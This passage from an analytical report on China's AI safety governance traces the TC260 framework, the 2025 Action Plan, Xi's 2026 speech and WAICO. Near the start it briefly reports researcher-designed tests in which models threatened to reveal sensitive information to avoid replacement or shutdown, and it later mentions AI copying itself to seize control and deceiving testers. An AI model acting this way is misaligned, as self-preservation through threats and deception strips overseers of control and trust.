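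The second report's evidence is also easier to check than TC260's because its footnotes cite the companies' own accounts. These include Anthropic's tests in fictional workplaces, where models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. The report makes clear that researchers designed these situations.

Its incident figures call for more caution. The first report put AI incidents at over 7,900 by 2024, while the second gives about 2,700 for that year. Both drew on the same monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so different counting methods may explain the gap. The second report warns that the monitor relies on media coverage and that a rise in records doesn't prove an equal rise in incidents.

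Of the 24 countries compared, about two-thirds have fairly stable arrangements for writing and updating standards. Only about a fifth have them for limiting what deployed AI can do, and fewer than 30 percent have them for reporting incidents and near misses. If that is right, most countries need people who can test models and somewhere to report incidents more than they need another set of guidelines.

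### Open models and the limits of labelling

Officials tend not to discuss the danger of releasing model weights when they are abroad. Tse and colleagues go furthest in addressing it. They want developers of open models to act at lower levels of dangerous ability than developers of closed ones, because a company that releases its weights can no longer watch for abuse or block users.

They judge each release by the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could help someone find flaws in hospital software. The first keeps its model closed and bans anyone who tries this. The second plans an open release, which it can't withdraw, so it has to ask beforehand whether criminals have the computers to run the model and whether hospitals could repair their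 software in time.

The document describes how open models help independent researchers, let hospitals and others keep sensitive data on their own premises, and give poorer countries access to advanced AI. It also points out that the largest models need costly computers and expertise, so mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. Z.AI develops large models itself, so it has an interest in showing that companies can release them responsibly.

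One of its arguments complicates the official message. A company that runs its own chatbot can add a hidden label to everything the chatbot produces. If the model is open, someone else can run it without the label, or retrain it to remove one that the developer built in. Chinese officials promote open models abroad, and Hong presents content labelling as the framework's best match with foreign rules, but wider use of open models will make that labelling harder to enforce.

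Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Leaving it out is debatable, because if a model turned out to evade shutdown, the developer of a closed model could withdraw it, but thousands of people might already have copies of an open one.

### Citation, praise and adoption

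Foreign readers can cite the framework as evidence of China's views, praise it, or adopt it by putting its contents into their own laws, standards or official guidance. Of these, only adoption would change what anyone outside China is required to do.

Citations of the framework are easy to find. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, cites it, and American researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, have analysed it closely. AGORA, an American database of AI policy documents, marks version 1.0 as an editors' pick in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. The entry also lists the framework as "enacted", which could mislead readers who don't know it is voluntary.

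Some citations come from inside China and are weaker evidence of interest abroad. The World Internet Conference's second report lists version 3.0 alongside the EU's AI Act and the American standards agency's risk framework. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice that open-source developers and communities should set clearer rules on disclosing risks and prohibited uses. Both documents are in English and will help spread TC260's ideas, but their authors are largely Chinese.

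Praise for the framework itself is less common. At Wuzhen, Alvin Wang Graylin (汪丛青), a digital fellow at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, said that China had built one of the world's most complete systems of AI rules. Graylin thought other countries could learn from China's habit of revising its rules, and gave the framework as an example. 科技日报 reports Graylin as saying that TC260 had updated the framework three times, but there have been only two updates, which makes three versions in total.

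The most favorable European assessment came in 2024 from SESEC, which called version 1.0 a neutral and adaptable toolbox, "well-suited for international adoption and collaboration." SESEC assessed the document's suitability and did not report that anyone had adopted it. "Neutral" is also a generous description, because version 1.0 listed foreign export restrictions among the risks of AI.

Foreign leaders have praised China's role in AI more often than they have praised the framework. At WAIC in July 2026, the president of Kazakhstan welcomed China's leadership in open-source AI, and Cambodia's prime minister called the conference an important platform for turning promises into partnerships. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, singled out Chinese tools that warn of natural disasters. China Youth Daily, which reported these remarks, does not quote any of the three speakers on the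 framework. The remarks are evidence of goodwill toward China's diplomacy and of interest in technology that other countries can use.

None of these accounts reports a foreign law, standard or official guide based on the framework. One may still exist, since a regulator could borrow from the framework without saying so, and version 3.0 had been out for less than three months by December 2026. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that version 1.0 wasn't adopted, because other governments had been able to use it for more than two years.

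Borrowing from the framework would be easier to recognise in specific classifications than in general principles. If Thailand's governance centre sorted the risks of agents into identity, reasoning, tools and memory, as TC260 does, the framework would be a likely source. An instruction to companies to keep AI under human control could have come from almost anywhere. The Nanning initiative would be a good place to start looking for borrowing.

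Many of the governments China hopes to reach already have their own guidance. Zeng and colleagues list two ASEAN guides on AI governance, an African Union strategy, an Arab charter on AI ethics and two Singaporean frameworks. A Southeast Asian regulator would need a reason to replace or supplement a regional guide with a Chinese one. TC260's advice on agents might be such a reason if the existing guides contain little about them.

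Chinese AI models are more widely used abroad than Chinese safety guidance. Xinhua reported from Wuzhen that Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, used Alibaba's open model Qwen to build a system that gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at Ugandan languages. Developers like Mwebaze can use a Chinese model without reading or following TC260's framework.

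## Which safety elements reached China's speeches and proposals from 2023 to 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, China's proposals to other governments included many of the safety measures in TC260's framework but few of the risks it describes. The 2025 Action Plan includes risk grading, testing and emergency response, in wording close to version 1.0 of the framework. It has no passage on AI helping people make weapons, and it leaves out the demand for human control that China made in the 2023 Initiative. The plan is vaguer than the Initiative about both weapons and loss of human control, even though TC260 had described these dangers in the meantime.

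### The Initiative came before the framework

Most of the safety content of the 2023 Initiative is in the fifth of its eleven proposals. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China asks for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management". Under the same proposal, developers ("R&D entities") should make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

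Both phrases about risk levels later appeared in version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260 made tiered management the first of its ten management measures and repeated the phrase about a testing system word for word. The English texts of the Initiative and the framework also both call for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". This overlap fits the proposal by Gao Lin of the CAC that the Initiative should guide the writing of standards. When version 1.0 came out, Gao called it one of the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

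The Initiative therefore included risk grading and human control before the framework did, but neither idea was new in China. Shenzhen and Shanghai had graded AI by risk in their 2022 regulations, and Sheehan found nearly the same demand for human control in ethical norms from 2021. Both ideas seem to have moved from domestic texts into an international proposal, and from there into national guidance.

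The government's 2025 white paper on national security, published after the framework, still borrowed from the Initiative. Its three promises on AI, from agile governance to rapid response, match the Initiative's fifth proposal and come in the same order.

The Initiative is less specific about dangers. Its demand for human control would cover both an AI system that copies itself to escape its developers and doctors who follow a chatbot's advice without checking it. Readers can't tell which of these worried the drafters, so the demand counts as general wording.

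The Initiative comes closest to addressing weapons when it calls for fighting "the misuse and malicious use of AI technologies by terrorists, extreme forces" and international criminal groups. Like Fu Cong's later appeal at the Security Council, this could refer to either propaganda or pathogens. The Initiative also asks major countries to be prudent with military AI, which is a separate problem. It does not mention AI-driven cyberattacks or models that deceive the people overseeing them, and it treats open-source release only as a benefit.

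The United Nations published China's letter presenting the Initiative under agenda items that included the Biological Weapons Convention, international information security, the criminal use of information technology and sustainable development. This is a small sign that diplomats saw a link to weapons. Governments normally ask for these items themselves, so China probably wanted officials who deal with weapons and crime to see the text.

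### What leaders told foreign audiences

In July 2024, two weeks before the Third Plenum, Premier Li Qiang made three suggestions at WAIC in Shanghai. According to a summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the first covered joint research, data flows and free trade in equipment. It also mentioned "security", referring to industrial supply chains.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, though not in his prepared speech. *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), the speech, presents AI as a source of growth that poorer countries might miss out on. Ding told the audience that the Third Plenum had adopted more than 300 reforms, but he did not mention that one of them was an AI safety supervision system.

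Ding discussed AI risk when he took a question afterwards. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), an official summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, reports that he compared safety measures to the brakes on a car. A driver on an expressway would not feel safe accelerating without knowing that the brakes worked. On this view, safety rules help a country develop AI faster, which is an easier argument to make to governments that want economic growth.

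The main danger Ding identified was "disorderly competition" between countries, which he called a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people neglect. He proposed giving the UN a central role and writing "strong and effective rules". He recommended the methods the UN had used in nuclear safety and biosecurity, which grouped AI with very dangerous technologies. The summary records no warning that AI could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon, although TC260 had published such a warning four months earlier.

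Ding also said that China had already put "robust regulatory systems, institutions and measures" in place. That fairly described the rules for public chatbots, but not the guidance on weapons misuse and loss of control, which was voluntary. A foreign listener could easily have assumed that robust regulation covered those dangers too.

Li returned to WAIC on 26 July 2025, three months after the Politburo's study session on AI. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) lists the risks Li named as "machine hallucinations, deep fakes and AI proliferation". Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deepfakes are everyday problems. "AI proliferation" could mean the spread of dangerous abilities or simply the widespread use of AI.

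Li also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). He wanted countries to agree urgently on how to balance development and security, according to CTILS's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*. He repeated the Initiative's demand for human control: "No matter how technology evolves, it should be under human control" (Pandaily, 2025, *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*).

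Li's main proposal was the organisation that became WAICO. Pandaily says it was intended to promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries, and align countries' strategies, rules and technical standards more closely. In version 1.0, TC260 had suggested studying an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries a stronger voice. Li's organisation shared that purpose but left "safety" out of its name. The two ideas may be unconnected.

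Xi promoted the proposed organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea that November.

### The Action Plan's thirteen points

The 2025 Action Plan came out on the day of Li's speech. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the preamble states that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", the phrase Xi had used in April, but it does not describe any of these risks.

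The first seven of the 13 points that follow are mostly about developing and spreading AI, including new uses in industry, data centres, open-source software, training data and energy. Point 8 covers standards, and point 9 covers use by governments. Point 10 is the one on safety, and it makes up about a tenth of the English text. The last three deal with the UN, training and other help for developing countries, and cooperation among companies and researchers.

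Points 9 and 12 also concern safety. Under point 9, governments should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in services such as healthcare and transport. Under point 12, leading AI countries could build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. If Brazil and China recognised each other's tests, for example, a company might need to test its model only once to sell it in both countries. The plan doesn't specify what the assessments should cover, so such a platform could make either tests for weapons knowledge or tests for offensive content standard in many countries.

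Point 11 of the plan supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Governments could discuss frontier risks there, although the plan mentions only "safe, fair and inclusive development".

China's UN ambassador sent the plan to the Secretary-General four days after its release. The covering letter (Permanent Representative of China to the United Nations, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025, in Spanish) lists only one agenda item, on following up UN conferences and summits on economic and social questions. It does not list the items on biological weapons, information security and crime that accompanied the 2023 Initiative. The choice of agenda item is weak evidence of what diplomats think, but it matches the contents of the plan.

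Some Chinese specialists also read the Action Plan mainly as a development document. In a Fudan University report on the plan's first year, published in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" but puts more weight on training, affordable access and industrial uses. Yao lists version 2.0 of the framework among China's domestic policies and the Action Plan among its international ones. Yao divides the report's chapter on risk into technological, application and "societal spillover" risks, much like the three classes in version 2.0. The Action Plan has no such classification.

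### Point 10 beside version 1.0

Point 10 has six sentences, and nearly all of it closely matches version 1.0 of the framework, the current version when the plan came out. The table lists the clauses of Point 10 in order.

| Point 10 of the Action Plan | Version 1.0 of the framework | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks promptly and propose targeted measures | Identify risks and propose "tailored preventive measures" | Kept, without the list of 26 risks |
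| "Explore" tiered management | "Implement" tiered management and register systems above a threshold | Weaker verb, no registration |
| Build a system for testing and evaluating risk | Set up a testing system based on risk levels | Kept |
| Share information and develop emergency response | The same, with incident reporting, emergency plans and drills | Kept, without the details |
| Improve protection of data and personal information | The same | Kept |
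| Apply secure development standards and make AI easier to interpret | The same | Kept |
| "Explore" ways to trace AI services and prevent misuse | Label AI output, and trace how people use AI to prevent weapons manufacture | Weapons removed |
| Share best practices on open platforms | The same | Kept |

Both texts also use the same odd English phrase in their passages on information sharing, "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats", where most writers would put "to" instead of "of". Two translators are unlikely to have chosen those eight words independently, so whoever prepared the English version of the plan probably had TC260's text at hand or had worked on it.

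Point 10 of the plan borrows selectively from TC260's framework. Six of the framework's ten management measures have a counterpart in point 10, but its chapter on risks, which includes the entries on weapons, cyberattacks and AI seizing control, has almost none. Point 10 calls for a system for testing AI, but the plan doesn't specify what to test for.

The wording on tiered management also weakened. In 2023, China asked countries to "carry out" tiered management, and in 2024 TC260 wanted to "implement" it, but by 2025 China was asking them to "explore" it. The plan also omits TC260's threshold for registration, one of the few measures in version 1.0 that target powerful models regardless of their use.

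Information sharing and emergency response could help most against severe dangers if governments filled in the details. If a testing institute in Singapore found that a popular model gave workable instructions for making a dangerous virus, Point 10 would give the institute a reason to warn other countries, but no guidance on whom to tell, how quickly, or what the model's developer should do next. Version 1.0 is a little clearer for companies inside China, because in it TC260 recommends that service providers promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.

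### What happened to weapons and human control

The next table shows whether each text covers the eight elements in specific words, in general words or not at all.

| Element | 2023 Initiative | Version 1.0, 2024 | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | General: "always remains under human control" | Specific: AI copies itself and tries to seize control | General: "controllability" |
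| Weapons misuse | General: misuse by terrorists | Specific: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | General: "misuse and abuse" |
| AI-driven cyberattack | General: misuse by criminal groups | Specific: finding flaws and writing malicious code | General: "misuse and abuse" |
| Deception or shutdown resistance | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Open-weight misuse | Absent | Absent | General: safety guidelines for open-source communities |
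| Risk grading | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | General: "rapid and effective response" | Specific | Specific on emergency response only |
| Developer duties | Specific: duties for "R&D entities" | Specific: regular safety tests | General: "secure development standards" |

China's language on **weapons misuse** became vaguer between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 Initiative mentions terrorists, extremists and criminal groups, but the 2025 Action Plan does not. In Chinese, the Initiative uses 恶用滥用 ("malicious use and abuse"), while the Action Plan uses 误用、滥用. 误用 means using something wrongly, often by mistake. "Abuse" can still cover a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, but someone who read only the plan might think first of a company using AI carelessly.

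The plan also keeps TC260's idea of tracing how people use AI, but drops version 1.0's example, the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

**Loss of control** remains only in the preamble, as a statement that countries should ensure AI is safe and controllable. Sheehan had already shown that "controllable" can refer to national control over technology. The preamble also calls for respect for national sovereignty, so a foreign official could read "controllable" as meaning either that people control AI systems or that countries control the AI they use. The 2023 wording about human control did not have this ambiguity.

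Li's speech makes the Action Plan's omission of human control harder to interpret. He asked for human control at the same conference, on the day the plan came out, so Chinese officials were clearly willing to say it to foreigners. China was also still using the 2023 wording in November 2025, when its written contribution (2025) to a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva opened with the text of the Initiative. The Action Plan had therefore not replaced the Initiative, and a government that received both would still find the demand for human control in the older one.

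Version 2.0 of the framework, with its new principle on loss of control, came out less than two months after the plan, so Chinese regulators had not lost interest in the subject. Lack of space does not fully explain the plan's omissions either, because the Initiative is considerably shorter and still mentions terrorists and human control.

The plan goes further than version 1.0 on **open models**. Point 5 calls for countries to "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities" and to let "non-sensitive" technology flow freely, which implies that some technology is too sensitive to share. TC260 had recommended open-source release in 2024 without matching safety guidelines, though it did want companies that supply models abroad to follow export controls. But the Chinese phrase for the plan's guidelines, 技术安全准则, could refer to ordinary software security, such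 as checking shared code for flaws. Point 5 also doesn't mention criminals removing a model's safeguards, which TC260 discussed that September.

The 2025 plan no longer makes clear which **duties fall on developers**. In 2023, developers themselves had to keep AI under human control. Almost every sentence of the 2025 plan begins with "we need to" or something similar, and "we" could be governments, companies or everyone. Under Version 1.0, developers were to test their models regularly, define the aims of each test in advance and write detailed reports. The only regular safety assessments in the plan are for AI that governments use, and it is not clear whether the government or the developer should carry them out.

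### Where the Chinese and English differ

The official English translation of the plan weakens one of its more useful proposals. In Chinese, point 10 calls for building 威胁信息共享和应急处置机制, or "mechanisms for sharing threat information and handling emergencies". The English reads "the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response".

"Mechanisms" suggests a standing arrangement, with contacts and procedures set up before anything goes wrong. Countries can share information without one, by publishing an occasional report. "Threat information" is also more precise than "information", because cybersecurity specialists use it to mean details of attacks, such as the malicious code involved, that defenders share with each other. The Chinese text therefore comes slightly closer than the English to referring to AI-driven cyberattacks, though it is still not specific. The phrase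 borrowed from TC260's English may partly explain the difference, since TC260 uses the word "mechanism" in its explanation of the measure but not in the heading.

The Chinese and English texts also differ in how they describe AI. In the first sentence of the Chinese, AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good that benefits humanity, whereas in the English it is one. The Chinese wording leaves open the possibility that AI will not benefit everyone, which fits better with the plan's later mention of unprecedented risks.

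Comparing English texts can also suggest a difference that may not exist in Chinese. In the Initiative, China supports a UN institution to deal with AI "development, security, and governance". In the English version of TC260's framework, the same request reads "development, safety, security, and governance". The Initiative's Chinese text has only *anquan*, so TC260's translators may just have used two English words for one Chinese one, though a foreign reader might conclude that TC260 had given the proposed institution a wider role.

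These choices also affect people who read the Action Plan in other languages. The UN lists English as the original language of its document containing the plan, so UN translators presumably worked from the English text. Diplomats who read the plan in Spanish are therefore likely to miss the "mechanisms" too.

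## What did Xi's 2026 Shanghai speech, WAICO and talks with Washington carry over?

In a speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping warned of the "malicious use" of AI and called for it to stay "always under human control", two ideas that the 2025 Action Plan had left out. He also named two of the framework's three risk classes and repeated his 2025 call for monitoring, warning and emergency response. He did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or deceptive models. WAICO, which 29 states had founded the day before, deals mainly with training, technology and the coordination of standards, and its agreement gives it no specific role in testing models or handling incidents. China and the United States have gone further on incidents and military AI, but the public record of their talks is mostly what officials said afterwards.

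### The April 2025 formula for a foreign audience

Xi gave the WAIC keynote for the first time in 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that he had previously given his most substantive speeches on AI at Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders had seen only summaries. This time the government published the whole speech in Chinese and English.

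Near the start of his speech, Xi raised the four "questions of the times" that version 3.0 of the framework later mentioned without explaining. He asked how people should get along with machines that think, how people can stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening. The first two could be about AI escaping human control, or just as well about robots at work or unfair loan decisions.

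Xi (2026), in *Full text*, then made four "observations", on innovation, risk, the world's civilisations and global governance. The observation on risk is about 100 words long in English. The table compares it with what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025.

| April 2025 | Second observation, July 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations, policy systems, application standards and ethical guidelines | "Laws and regulations" | Shorter |
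| 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 (monitoring, warning, emergency response) | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 | Identical |
| "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | "Inherent and secondary risks" | Types of risk replace the adjective |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" | "Secure and controllable" | "Reliable" dropped |
| Not in the formula | "Prevent abuses and malicious use" | Added |
| Not in the formula | "Always under human control" | Added, from the 2023 Initiative |
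| Not in the formula | Opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" | Added |

Xi proposed only the shorter version to foreign governments. The longer list of laws, standards and ethics and the full phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" appear later in the speech, where he describes what China is doing at home.

Xi used the same twelve characters for the three systems, but he was now asking every country, not just Chinese officials, to build them. He did not say whether countries should build their own systems or share them. Kenya could follow the advice by opening a national office for AI incidents or by joining a warning network with its neighbours. The network would be much more useful if a dangerous model spread across borders.

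The English is also firmer than the Chinese. In the English, Xi wants countries to "put in place" these systems. In Xinhua's Chinese text, he wants them to 推动构建 the systems, roughly "promote the building of" them, which a government could do without ever having one in place.

The wording on "malicious use" matters more. Xi's Chinese phrase, 滥用恶用, reverses the order of the two words used in the 2023 Initiative. The Action Plan had replaced 恶用, malicious use, with the milder 误用. Xi's wording again clearly covers people who set out to do harm with AI, though he left out the Initiative's mention of terrorists and criminal groups.

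The translators again had to choose between "safe" and "secure" for *anquan*. They wrote "secure and controllable" in the second observation, but "safe, secure and controllable" in the later passage on China's own policy. In Chinese, that later passage says *anquan*, "reliable" and "controllable", so the translators seem to have translated *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure" and left out "reliable". Someone reading only the English might think Xi had promised safety at home and asked other countries only for security.

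### Does "inherent and secondary risks" come from the framework?

The Chinese phrase is 内生和衍生风险, and TC260 uses 内生 and 衍生 for two of its three classes of risk. It added the class of secondary risks in September 2025, ten months before the speech. Xi's speechwriters seem more likely to have borrowed the words from the framework than to have chosen them independently, because the pair is unusual in a leader's speech. But both words are common, so an independent choice is possible.

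Xi left out application risks, the second of the framework's three classes of risk, which is where TC260 put help with weapons in version 1.0. His next sentence partly fills the gap by mentioning abuses and malicious use. Fu Cong named the same two classes as Xi when he addressed the Security Council that September, so he may have been following Xi's speech rather than the framework.

A listener who didn't know the framework would have learned little from the words "inherent" and "secondary". Xinhua tried to explain them two days later in a Chinese commentary on the second observation, which gave "technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems" as examples of inherent and secondary risks. This fits TC260's scheme poorly, since regulatory systems belong among the responses to risk. The commentary's more detailed examples were biased algorithms that widen the digital divide, information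 cocoons and the misuse of personal data. A reader would not guess from these that the framework also uses "inherent risk" for a model's opaque reasoning, or that version 3.0 would soon use it for a model that deceives its testers.

Foreign specialists took the phrase more seriously. Arcesati thought the distinction could be a sign that Xi was worried about safety flaws in how models are designed. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was struck by how prominent the risks were, because Chinese leaders had usually mentioned safety briefly or at the end of a speech. Xi had also spent more time on AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and linked it to the progress of Chinese models, which had made the dangers of advanced AI seem less distant. She was unsure whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

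### One clause on loss of control

Xi returned to risk in his closing lines, calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". According to Arcesati, this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) specifically in connection with AI. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general.

In the official bilingual text, the Chinese sentence is stronger than the English. It uses the pattern 越…越 ("the more… the more") to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. Read literally, it implies that a country whose AI industry is speeding up should be doing more about loss of control each year. The English loses that link because it begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" and then just lists things to do.

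*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns about superintelligence, quotes the sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control. That is a natural reading, but MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, and its quotation leaves out the part about keeping AI beneficial and making AI regulation precise.

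Arcesati was more cautious. She could not tell from the speech whether Chinese leaders were worried about alignment as international safety researchers use the word. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had used a wider idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power. On that view, a judge who always accepts a computer's recommendation has lost control, even if the computer works as its makers intended.

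Other visitors to the conference had different impressions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the Chinese regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid relatively little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons. Graylin concluded that foreign proposals about loss of control of AI were unlikely to gain much support in China, but that proposals about criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons might do better.

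Version 3.0 of the framework came out two months later with loss of control in all three risk classes, so at least some people around the regulator were more interested than Graylin's contacts suggested. The speech is good evidence that China's top leader now accepts the phrase in public, but it doesn't show what he means by it.

The Chair's Statement, the host's summary of the conference, had a little more on methods. As quoted in Xinhua's commentary, it proposes faster work on standards for safety, industry and ethics, and "exploring" the management of AI by category and level. The statement therefore included risk grading, with the same weak verb as in the 2025 Action Plan. Xi did not mention risk grading or give developers any duties.

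### National security and open models

About a quarter of the second observation is on a different subject. Xi asked countries to oppose both overstretching national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name a country. Xinhua's commentary called this a crux of global AI governance, and also criticised technical barriers and the politicisation of scientific cooperation. Both are standard Chinese complaints about American export controls.

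Xi's sentence could make it harder to cooperate on some of the dangers covered by the framework. If a government refused to let a company export a model because it can help design a pathogen, the refusal would be both a national security restriction and a sensible safety measure. Xi did not say how to tell a justified restriction from an overstretched one, so a country that wanted the model could cite his speech against the refusal.

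China may face the same question about its own models. According to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, while the heads of Chinese AI companies said nobody had pressed them to stop releasing model weights. By late October, Concordia AI was explaining "China's new AI export controls" to its readers and judged them "not the end of open weight".

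In his first observation, Xi encouraged open source without mentioning misuse. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China found this notable because the risk of releasing a model grows as models become more powerful. She thought China saw a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology and was not ready to give it up. She also expected regulators to test more models for dangerous abilities before release and to set stricter rules on what companies could publish. If she is right, regulators would be warning Chinese developers about the danger of open models while China told foreign audiences mainly about the benefits.

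### What Xi offered

Xi made three specific promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars
- AI application centres with six groups of countries: BRICS, ASEAN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the African Union, the Arab League and CELAC, which brings together Latin American and Caribbean states
- use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI, in 30 countries

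None of these is about frontier safety. MAZU's early warnings are for storms. The training comes closest, because countries need people who can test models and could use some of the places to train them. Xi did not say what the courses would teach, and with an average of 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, even a course on testing would reach only a few people in each country.

### Who joined WAICO

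Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in the audience. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses the regional grouping from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

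| Region | Founders (29) | Later signatories (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
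| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No major Western democracy signed. Singapore and Thailand didn't sign either, though officials from both spoke at China's AI meeting with ASEAN in Nanning that September. Most signatories have little AI industry of their own. China is the only signatory with companies near the frontier, so an agreement among the members on how to test advanced models would apply mainly to Chinese developers.

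SESEC calls all 37 countries members, but signing the agreement is only the first step. It takes effect once three states have ratified it, and China's legislature ratified it on 6 November.

Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body outside the UN system. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres nonetheless calls WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. That Initiative, however, had supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

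### Can WAICO set standards, test models or handle incidents?

The agreement is public, and SESEC links to a copy on the Digital Watch website. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes it in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), which says the aim is for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) uses almost the same wording, and neither summary explains what "safe" covers.

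Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 has four purposes: making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap in access to AI, and dealing collectively with AI risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and sets out its functions:

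- matching what some members need with what others can supply
- helping countries build their AI skills and capacity
- coordinating strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on science and open-source AI
- promoting global governance alongside the UN process
- working with other international organisations

Even with the civilian limit, WAICO could still discuss most of the dangers in TC260's framework. A terrorist who uses a commercial chatbot to plan a biological attack is misusing a civilian product, and so is a criminal who retrains an open model for hacking. But although risk appears among WAICO's purposes, none of its functions is specifically about risk.

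| Task | What the agreement provides | What WAICO would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Coordination of national rules and technical standards | A clear power to make standards binding |
| Testing models | No specific function | Experts, computers and access to the models |
| Handling incidents | No specific function | Contact points, and rules on what to report and when |

**Standards** are the most realistic of the three. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's functions. Members could agree to recognise the same tests or use TC260's five risk levels. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but does not point to an article that gives it this power. Without such an article,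 members could adopt or ignore a WAICO standard.

WAICO is the easiest way for the framework to spread abroad. Version 3.0 recommends it as a place for countries to coordinate their rules, and most other members have less experience than China in writing them. SESEC asks whether the result would be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. For the gravest risks, though, China would first need domestic standards, and most of those are still drafts or plans.

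**Testing** would need a new body, because WAICO has only two permanent organs, a Council of member states that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could create a testing centre if members wanted one. WAICO can earn revenue from projects, and Article 9 allows contributions from companies as well as governments, so a developer could end up helping to pay for the centre that tests its models. The Council has to approve such contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes, which offers some protection against a conflict of interest.

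Members would also have to agree. The Council tries to reach consensus and falls back on a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If all 29 founders ratified, 20 would need to attend, and 14 votes could then carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) With only three ratifications, two countries could hold a meeting. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

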